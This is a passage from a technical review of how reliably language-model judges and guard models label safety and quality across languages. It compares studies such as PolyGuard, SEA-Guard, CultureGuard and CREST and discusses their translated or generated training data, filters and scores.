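Average scores from the prompted models differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to score high, while English, French, Italian and Spanish tended to score low. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81, so languages with less text generally scored higher.

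Pairwise accuracy was often above 90%, but when the team applied the same cut-off to all languages, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. In the safety category, one reward model had a pairwise accuracy of 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

The acceptance rate includes both good and bad responses, so it does not directly measure how much harmful text passed. But if half the responses were the worse ones in their pairs, a model that accepted 67% of all responses in Ukrainian must have accepted at least a third of the worse ones, which would make the cut-off too lenient. The same cut-off would be too strict in English, where a model that accepted 23% must have rejected more than half of the better responses.

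Zhou and colleagues describe their data as professionally translated by people, but according to *M-RewardBench* (2024), which introduced the dataset, Google Translate produced the translations, and people then checked them and removed faulty items. This means the English responses are originals and the others are mostly machine translations. If judges prefer machine-translated text, that could lower the English scores relative to the rest. If the preference is stronger in low-resource languages, it could also contribute to the differences among the other languages. Translation errors that hide the flaws in a bad response would have a similar effect.

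The team attributes the differences between languages to the models' uncertainty. Languages whose text was less predictable to the models got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 23 languages. Zhang and colleagues found that judges prefer predictable text, but they compared two versions in the same language. Within a single language, Zhou and colleagues also found that less predictable chat responses usually scored lower. Language still predicted the score after the team accounted for uncertainty, so uncertainty explains only part of the difference.

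The team also tested two prompted judges on safety. Acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 19.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 32.7 points for Qwen3-32B. Shifting each language's scores by a fixed amount, as in the example above, reduced this gap by 60.9% on average. Some of the gap remained because scores were more spread out in some languages than in others. The correction also requires the system to identify the language, which is unreliable for text that mixes languages.

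### When comparisons work better than scores

If the bias adds about the same amount to every score in a language, comparing two responses in that language should cancel it. *MuRating* (2025), a study of how to select training text, provides some evidence for this. It translated 200 pairs of English texts into Arabic and another 200 into Spanish, then had GPT-4o judge their general quality. Scores for the same text varied considerably between languages, especially in the middle of the scale, even after the team averaged 20 ratings. GPT-4o's judgments were more stable when it chose the better text in a pair.

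Comparisons are not always reliable, though. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between answers to professionally translated exam questions in 15 languages. They were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some did little better than guessing. When the question was in English, most judges favoured an English answer over one in another language. The answers' predictability explained only part of this preference.

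That result is consistent with the generous scores for lower-resource languages, because scoring texts separately and comparing them side by side are different tasks. A team that uses comparisons should therefore keep both texts in the same language and check that the judge understands that language. Comparisons also do not supply an attack success rate, because the better of two responses can still be harmful. The team needs a standard for judging each response by itself.

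### Consistency across languages and dialects

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. They tested five models on question answering, maths, translation, summaries and dialogue. The tests covered 25 languages in total and included no safety labels. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, and treated the judge's verdicts in each language as a separate rater.

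Fu and Liu report a low average kappa of about 0.3, but the values they list for individual models and tasks average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages. Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, had no clear advantage, and larger models were not reliably more consistent. Fu and Liu propose combining verdicts in an ensemble, which improved consistency.

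Kappa understates how consistent some of these judges are. The judges saw only correct reference answers, so a good judge would almost always say "correct", and kappa tends to be low when one label dominates. On one question-answering test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. These figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time, so its inconsistency was mostly not a practical problem. Llama 3.3's inconsistency was a practical problem. It had a similar kappa of 0.15 on translations but accepted only 54% of them, which implies that its verdicts matched just 58% of the time.

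Since all the answers were correct, every wrong verdict in this study was too strict. The study could not have detected the leniency towards bad responses that Zhou and colleagues found.

Toxicity ratings are closer to safety labelling. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2025) converted English sentences that people had rated for toxicity into 60 language varieties from ten groups, including Arabic, Bengali, Finnish and Kurdish. Five models then rated the sentences on a five-level scale. Their consistency across languages and dialects ranged from 83% to 91%, but their agreement with the human ratings was much lower.

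GPT-4.1 had the highest consistency across languages, 91.0%, but the lowest agreement with people, 57.2%. On the study's measure, its ratings typically differed by about 0.4 levels between languages and by about 1.7 levels from people's ratings. A judge that gave every sentence the same rating would score 100% for consistency, however wrong its ratings were.

Most of the disagreement between the models' toxicity ratings and those of human raters was already present in English, though language and dialect made it worse. On a related measure where 100 means identical ratings, the models averaged 68.9 in English and 61.5 across all ten groups, with a low of 57.5 in Kurdish.

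The varieties came mainly from machine translation and software that imitates dialects, plus recordings of one Bengali speaker. The human ratings were of the English sentences, so translation errors could account for part of the extra disagreement. Two of the models often failed to return a usable rating, so Gemma's consistency score is based on only 13 of the 380 sentences and a Mistral model's on 61.

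### The joint testing exercise

The broadest direct comparison of human and model safety labels comes from a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how participants tested two open models in ten languages with up to 699 prompts per language. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, which meant both safe and relevant. Human annotators then reviewed the responses. The table shows how often their verdicts differed from the judge's:

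| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Japanese had the highest disagreement rate and Swahili one of the lowest, so disagreement did not simply follow resource level. Differences in the prompts may explain part of this. Adversarial prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English set that included them, but the Cantonese set, with about 150 prompts, had no adversarial prompts. Most languages also had few annotators, so one unusually strict or lenient person could have affected a result.

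Disagreements were most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The judge often accepted these responses. When asked about DNA-testing a named person's hair, for example, one model gave an answer that the judge accepted as factual, noting its warning, but the annotator thought it encouraged the test. English guard models make a similar mistake when a harmful answer contains a refusal.

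These errors are large compared with the differences the exercise was meant to measure. By the human labels, the share of acceptable responses in other languages was within about 10 to 15 points of English. If the judge's errors in Japanese were mostly lenient, they could have hidden a gap of that size. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages, apart from some outliers, and that human language experts helped find errors in them.

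The true disagreement may be even higher, because annotators who could see the judge's verdict may have been inclined to accept it. Vij and colleagues recommend blind testing in future.

### Where safety judges agree with people

Other checks on safety labels have been more favourable. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), an annotator labelled 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of languages without seeing the labels from the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two agreed closely on whether responses were harmful, with a kappa of 0.86, and agreement was stable across the three forms. This is good evidence for that judge, but it comes from one annotator and two languages with plenty of training data.

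*IndicSafe* used GPT-4o to classify 60,000 responses in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or refusals. Bilingual reviewers checked 5% of them, and kappa was about 0.64. The sample covered all 12 languages, but a single average could hide poor agreement in one of them.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* used the majority verdict of three models to judge whether responses were harmful. Humans labeled 100 responses per language that the judges had called harmful and 100 that they had called harmless, and their labels matched the verdict about 94% of the time. Even with high agreement, the judges could miss many harmful responses when most responses are harmless. Suppose they label 1,000 of 10,000 responses harmful and 9,000 harmless, and 6% of the labels in each group are wrong. They have wrongly flagged 60 responses and missed 540 harmful ones. The true number of harmful responses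 is 940 + 540 = 1,480, so the real rate is 14.8%, not 10%. Teams that check a judge this way should report the error rate for each group separately and use both rates to correct the total.

A judge's reliability also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were fairly reliable on obvious harms such as violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Language and style affected how consistent a judge was, and different judges often disagreed about the same response. A judge that does well on blatantly harmful requests may therefore do much worse on borderline prompts, where translation is also most likely to change a label.

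### How often researchers check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed papers from computational linguistics conferences, journals and workshops. Of 650 papers that mentioned model judges in their titles or abstracts, 49 also mentioned multilingual or low-resource settings, and 33 of those used a model to evaluate outputs. The search would have missed papers that named only a specific language, as well as work published elsewhere.

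GPT models served as judges in 26 of the 33 papers, and 15 papers used judges from only one model family. A weakness shared by GPT models could affect many published results. Twenty-three papers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but some did so only in English. One paper built a dialogue judge for five languages but tested it against human ratings only in English.

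Eight of the 33 papers did not test the judge at all. Three of these eight used the judge on text in low-resource languages, including one that treated the judge's preferences as correct in 18 languages. Only four of the 33 papers dealt with safety or toxicity, and three of those four were among the eight.

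## Guard models trained on translated or locally generated data

Mistakes by translators and model judges pass into guard models through the training data. Most developers of multilingual guard models still translate English data, while a few have a language model write prompts about the target region in that region's languages. Guard models trained on translated data have done better in tests than the known faults of translation would suggest, but few of those tests contain text that people wrote in the target language.

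### From 13 training languages to 100

*CREST* describes two small classifiers built on XLM-R, which covers 100 languages. To choose training languages, the team translated MultiJail into all 100 and averaged XLM-R's internal representations of the text in each language. They used these averages to group the languages into eight clusters, then picked one or two high-resource languages from each, 13 in total. They trained the classifiers on Aegis2, a set of about 30,000 human-labelled English examples, and on machine translations of it into the other 12 languages.

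The team tested the classifiers on 11 low-resource languages absent from this data. Across six safety tests, the larger classifier's average F1 was 86.3% in English and 84.8% in the 11 languages, with a low of 82.6% in Icelandic. Training on the target language made little difference. A classifier trained on Assamese scored 84.7% in Assamese, and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9%. In Sindhi, the classifier trained on Hindi did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi.

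Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, also found that training on a few languages gave most of the benefit of training on many. Increasing the number of training languages from two to four raised their guard model's average F1 on prompts in 17 languages from 79.1% to 84.3%. Increasing it from four to 12 added only one more point.

CREST's non-English tests were machine translations too, and several contain only harmful prompts. On such a test, a classifier that flags more of everything gets a higher F1. Breaking down the larger classifier's scores suggests that this happened:

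| Test | Contents | English | Average of 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam-2K | Harmful only | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful only | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| JBB-Behaviors | Half harmless | 78.1% | 73.7% |

The classifier did as well as in English, or better, on tests that did not penalize false alarms, but it did worse on tests that did. A classifier that flagged every prompt in JBB-Behaviors would score 66.7%.

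The larger classifier also did poorly on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of culturally sensitive material that was not made by translation. It scored 56.8%, while DuoGuard, a model of similar size that had scored 13 points lower than it on the six English tests, scored 76.6%. *CREST* presents this as a sign of the limits of machine-translated data. The subject matter is also different, so translation may not be the cause.

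### Translating the message instead of the training data

A developer can also keep the classifier in English and translate users' messages. *Translate, then Detect* found that in 13 of 16 languages, this approach outperformed classifiers trained on a different kind of text from the test posts. It outperformed classifiers trained on the same kind of text as the test posts in only three of seven languages.

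The 13 wins for translation also come from comparing the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best direct classifier, chosen after the results were known. With one fixed classifier for both routes, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages. Translating helped more where translation quality was higher, so relying on it could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages.

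Translating messages is therefore a good choice when the translator is good and nobody has labelled suitable local data. None of the study's classifiers had been trained on translations, so its results are not direct evidence about that approach.

### How SEA-Guard generates and labels its data

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had models generate prompts about seven Southeast Asian countries and used no translated safety data. They did this partly because neighbouring countries can share a custom but follow different rules. People bathe Buddha images at the start of Songkran, the new year festival, in Myanmar and at the end of it in Thailand, so advice that suits one country would be inappropriate in the other.

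Each data request combines a country with one of 53 topics, one of eight uses, such as asking for a recommendation, and one of three labels: safe, sensitive or harmful. That gives 1,272 combinations per country, and the program favours the ones with the fewest examples so far. A model expands the request into detailed guidelines. Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B, a model adapted to the region's languages, then writes each prompt in both English and the local language.

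It writes as one of six personas, either a foreigner in the country or a local person from one of five age groups. The personas should vary the tone, but the local ones differ only in age, so none of them specifies a rural dialect or a minority's way of speaking. Another step paraphrases the prompts to make a guard model trained on them less likely to rely on keywords, and four models write responses.

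To label each text, a model reasons about it ten times, each time choosing one of five grades from safe (0) through sensitive (0.5) to harmful (1). The text is labelled safe if the average grade is below 0.33, harmful if it is above 0.66, and sensitive if it is in between. Five "safe" grades and five "harmful" grades average 0.5, the same as ten "sensitive" grades. The sensitive label therefore mixes texts that the model consistently grades as sensitive with texts that it grades inconsistently, much as SEA-SafeguardBench's human labels mix agreement and disagreement.

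The pipeline drops any prompt whose label differs from the one requested, which probably removes many borderline cases. Models also check that each prompt fits its country, topic and use, but they check only the English version and apply the result to the local-language version. They would therefore miss a Burmese prompt that had drifted from the English. About a million examples per language remained after these checks.

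### The bag-of-words filter

The team then removed examples that a very simple classifier could label from their vocabulary. A bag-of-words classifier knows which words a text contains but not their order. The filter works in rounds:

1. Give every word a weight for each label, using local mutual information, the measure that identified WildGuard's keywords.
2. Add up the weights of the words in each example to get *α*, the classifier's confidence in the recorded label.
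3. Remove the 0.2% of examples with the highest *α*.
4. Recalculate the weights from the remaining examples and repeat, for at most 100 rounds.

The filter can stop early if words have become poor predictors. With two labels, it measures this as

*β* = average of |*α* − 0.5|

For three examples with *α* of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.45, the distances from 0.5 are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, so their average, *β*, is 0.20. The filter stops when *β* is below 0.005 and no longer falling. If each round removes 0.2% of the examples, cutting a million to the final 870,000 takes about 70 rounds, so the filter evidently stopped before the limit.

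Suppose 100 examples contain the word "refund", and 90 of them are harmful because they concern scams. The filter removes only examples whose labels can be predicted correctly from their words. If it removes 50 of the 90, the harmful share falls from 90% to 80%. The ten harmless examples stay, and a guard model learns from them not to rely on the word.

The stopping rule is weaker than it looks because it measures the word classifier's confidence, not its accuracy. A classifier that gave every correct label 50.4% confidence would be right every time, but *β* would be only 0.004.

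The filter may also remove useful examples. A common local slur can be what makes a message harmful, but the filter treats it like any other predictive word. Losing these examples would be especially wasteful because translated data tends to lack local insults. Blatant requests are also at risk, since most of their words predict the same label. Long texts are at risk because adding up more weights tends to give more extreme totals. Thai and Burmese don't put spaces between words, so the filter's results in those languages also depend on how the software divides the text.

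The filter removed 13% of the data, so many such examples probably remain. Tasawong and colleagues report that a guard model trained on the filtered data was about as accurate as one trained on the full million examples. This is weak support for the filter, because a model trained on only 200,000 examples was also competitive on average, and removing 13% at random might have done no harm either. To show that the filter reduces shortcuts, they would need to compare it with random removal and test the model on examples where keywords suggest the wrong label.

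### What 32 native speakers found

The team hired 32 native speakers to review 100 examples each. The reviewers rated 79.5% of the examples as good in both label and writing, 12.3% as correctly labelled but borderline in writing, and 8.2% as poor in both. About 92% of the labels were therefore acceptable, a good result for data that models wrote and labelled.

Quality was much lower in Burmese, which accounted for most of the poor examples. Some of the text mixed Burmese with Thai and English, which led to wrong labels. Only four of the 32 reviewers checked Burmese, and they covered 400 examples. If those included more than half of the roughly 264 poor examples, about a third of the Burmese sample was poor. At that rate, the full Burmese set would contain nearly 300,000 bad examples. Generating text directly in a language the model handles badly can evidently do as much damage as a bad translation.

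### Scores on culturally specific prompts

SEA-Guard's main results are in AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A guard model gives each prompt a harm score, and a developer chooses the cut-off above which it flags prompts. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all cut-offs:

AUPRC = sum of (increase in recall × precision at that point)

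Suppose a guard model ranks five prompts from most to least suspicious, and their correct labels, in that order, are harmful, safe, harmful, safe and safe. Flagging only the top prompt gives 50% recall and 100% precision. Flagging the top three raises recall to 100% and lowers precision to 67%. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83, which the papers would write as 83.

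Part of any drop in AUPRC from the general part of SEA-SafeguardBench to the culturally specific part comes from the lower share of harmful prompts. Random guessing gets an AUPRC equal to that share, which is 58% in the general part and 22% in the culturally specific part, where sensitive prompts count as safe. Guessing always gets an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the share.

The table compares four models. Native speakers wrote the "clear local prompts" to be plainly safe or harmful. The culturally specific prompts ask for content about things people should not do in a particular country.

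| Model | Training | Clear local prompts, regional languages | Culturally specific, English | Culturally specific, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | Mostly translated safety data | 94.9 | 53.8 | 41.0 |
| SEA-Guard-8B | Generated regional safety data | 98.6 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | Safety data, no regional training | 96.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | General-purpose, not a guard model | 97.0 | 65.8 | 65.3 |

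On the culturally specific prompts in regional languages, SEA-Guard leads PolyGuard by 18 points but does not lead ShieldGemma, which is over three times its size. Gemma-3, which Tasawong and colleagues tested without any guard training, beats all three. A large model's general knowledge can evidently make up for a lack of regional safety data, although running a 27-billion-parameter model on every message costs much more.

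PolyGuard's score of 94.9 on the clear prompts is the best evidence here for translated data, because native speakers wrote those prompts in their own languages. PolyGuard was trained on translated data and still recognised plain harm in native text. It did much worse on the other prompts, which depend on local taboos.

AUPRC does not show how a guard model behaves at its normal cut-off. At that cut-off, SEA-Guard-8B flagged 47.5% of the culturally specific prompts that count as safe, and PolyGuard flagged 60.7%. Many of those prompts are sensitive, so flagging some of them is understandable. But SEA-Guard also flagged 28.6% of the harmless prompts in the general part, compared with 12.2% for Llama Guard 3. A developer would have to raise SEA-Guard's cut-off before using it.

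### Why the 18 points do not measure the effect of translation

PolyGuard and SEA-Guard differ in language coverage as well as in how their data was made. Thai is the only Southeast Asian language among the 17 that *PolyGuard* covers. The model scored 6 points lower on the Thai prompts than on their English versions, and an average of 15 points lower in the other six languages, so part of its low score comes from languages it was never trained on. But SEA-Guard-8B also led in Thai, by 80.6 to 61.6, so language coverage doesn't explain the whole gap.

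The base models differ too. SEA-Guard-8B started from a model that already had extra training on the region's languages. When the team trained several other base models on 100,000 of the same examples, only the ones it chose did well, so the data alone was evidently not enough. The team also compared the candidates on the test sets, which may make the final scores slightly too high.

Knowledge from earlier training can affect how well a model classifies prompts, even without any safety data. Tasawong and colleagues told three general-purpose models to consider the country's norms when classifying the culturally specific prompts. This raised the Southeast Asian model's AUPRC in regional languages by 7.3 points but lowered Llama 3.3's by 2.7 and GPT-4o's by 1.5.

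The guard models also follow different policies. The same team built SEA-SafeguardBench and SEA-Guard, and both treat content that conflicts with a country's traditions as potentially harmful. PolyGuard's categories come from an American-led industry standard. If PolyGuard labels a request to defend criticism of a religion safe, SEA-SafeguardBench may count that as an error, even though PolyGuard applied its own policy correctly. PolyGuard scored 7.4 points lower than SEA-Guard even on the English versions, where unfamiliar languages and translated wording can't explain the gap.

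Finally, professionals translated the culturally specific prompts from English into the regional languages. The prompts test local knowledge, but not how a guard model handles the way people in the region write.

Locally generated data also worked well on translated tests. On a general safety test that another team made with Google Translate, SEA-Guard-8B scored 95.6 in regional languages. A PolyGuard model scored 80.8, even though its translated training data came from the same English collection as the test. The missing languages probably explain much of this gap as well.

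### Changing the data and keeping the base model

Experiments that train the same base model on different data avoid several of these problems, and *PolyGuard* includes one. Its training set combines 1.47 million machine-translated examples with 0.43 million real conversations between people and chatbots, and the team also trained models on each part alone. PolyGuardPrompts, the first test in the table, is a translation. The last column shows recall because its tests contain only harmful text, while the other columns show F1.

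| Base model | Training data | PolyGuardPrompts | Other multilingual tests | Harmful text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Translated | 85.0% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| | Real conversations | 64.7% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| | Both | 83.8% | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Ministral 8B | Translated | 84.3% | 73.9% | 77.1% |
| | Real conversations | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.8% |
| | Both | 83.4% | 73.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Translated | 82.2% | 70.0% | 74.8% |
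| | Real conversations | 59.4% | 65.1% | 72.2% |
| | Both | 80.1% | 70.4% | 78.8% |

On PolyGuardPrompts, models trained on real conversations scored about 20 points lower than models trained on translations. On the other tests, the two larger models did as well or better when trained on real conversations, even though that training set had less than a third as many examples. A developer who used only PolyGuardPrompts would miss this and conclude that translated data is far better.

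This resembles the 2020 finding that models trained on translations do best on translated tests, but translation may not be the reason. PolyGuardPrompts and the translated training data come from the same English collection, so they also share subjects and labelling rules. GPT-4o translated the test and two other systems translated the training data, so the models cannot simply have learned one system's patterns. The higher recall on harmful text could also mean that training on real conversations made the larger models stricter.

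Two other results from *PolyGuard* favour translation. Removing the worst translations from the training data did not reliably improve the models. When three people judged both the English and translated versions of 50 samples per language, their majority labels for the two versions agreed almost perfectly (alpha of 0.94), although agreement between annotators was only 0.46. The 0.94 may be too high, because the same people saw both versions and would tend to repeat their answers.

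GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, so they are not a clean alternative either. A language's inclusion in PolyGuard also doesn't guarantee that it is well covered. *PL-Guard* notes that PolyGuard covers Polish mostly through machine-translated data and assigns its risk categories automatically, and reports that a significant gap remains for languages with moderate resources.

### CultureGuard's adaptation and filtering

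Joshi and colleagues trained one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on four versions of their data. They started with plain translations, then added local adaptation, synthetic jailbreak prompts and a quality filter. The table shows F1 averaged over all eight of their tests, with three of the tests shown separately:

| Training data | Average | PolyGuardPrompts, prompts | XSafety | Aya red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
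| Plain translation | 81.7% | 74.9% | 59.9% | 93.8% |
| With local adaptation | 82.8% | 78.9% | 62.9% | 94.9% |
| With jailbreak prompts | 83.1% | 79.4% | 62.8% | 95.5% |
| With quality filter | 84.2% | 79.3% | 67.0% | 96.8% |

For the adaptation, one model picked out the English examples tied to a particular culture. Another rewrote them for the target culture, still in English, and Google Translate translated the results. Four models relabelled each rewritten example, and the team kept it only if the majority label matched the original. GPT-4o gave the adaptations an average rating of 3.74 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some examples came back unchanged.

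Adaptation raised the average by 1.1 points. About four-fifths of that gain came from PolyGuardPrompts and XSafety, which are translated tests with little local content. The gain on Aya, which native speakers wrote, was also 1.1 points. If cultural knowledge were the main benefit, the gains should be largest on tests with local content. Rewriting may have helped mostly by making the examples more varied, or relabelling may have removed bad examples.

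To detect label drift, the quality filter translates each example back into English and keeps it only if an English guard model gives the original and the back-translation the same label. This also discards good translations whose back-translations are poor, and borderline examples that the guard model labels inconsistently. A model judge then removes poor translations.

The filter raised average F1 by another point. F1 rose by 1.3 to 4.2 points on the four tests that consist mostly or entirely of harmful prompts, but changed by −0.6 to +0.9 points on the four that mix harmful and harmless text. The filtered data may simply have made the guard model stricter. False-alarm rates would show whether it did, but the main results give only F1.

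### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains the same base model on native prompts and on translations of the same prompts. To do so, a team could collect several thousand harmful and harmless prompts from speakers of one language, then translate them into English and back. This would produce two training sets with the same requests, one in the writers' own words and one with traces of translation. Native speakers would label both sets without knowing which was which, so the team could remove requests whose meaning had changed.

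The team would train one copy of the model on each set, with several training runs per set, and test both copies on new native prompts and new translated ones. A different translator should produce the test translations. These are invented shares of harmful prompts caught, at cut-offs that give both copies the same false-alarm rate:

| Training set | Native test | Translated test |
|---|---|---|
| Native prompts | 85% | 84% |
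| Translated prompts | 79% | 86% |

Here the copy trained on translations does worse only on native text, so it must have learned something specific to translated writing. If it did worse on both tests, translation would only have lowered the quality of the data. If the copies did equally well on both, a team could translate its data without worrying about style. With 1,000 harmful prompts in each test and recall near 80%, the margin of error on a difference in recall would be about 3.5 points, so the experiment could detect a six-point gap.

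This comparison would take less work with SEA-Guard's data, because its generator wrote every prompt in both English and a regional language. A team could machine-translate the English prompts, train a second copy of SEA-Guard's base model on the translations, and test it against the existing SEA-Guard. The topics and policy would also be the same for both. Since a model wrote both versions of the prompts, the test would compare translation with local generation, but it wouldn't show how much worse either is than prompts written by people.
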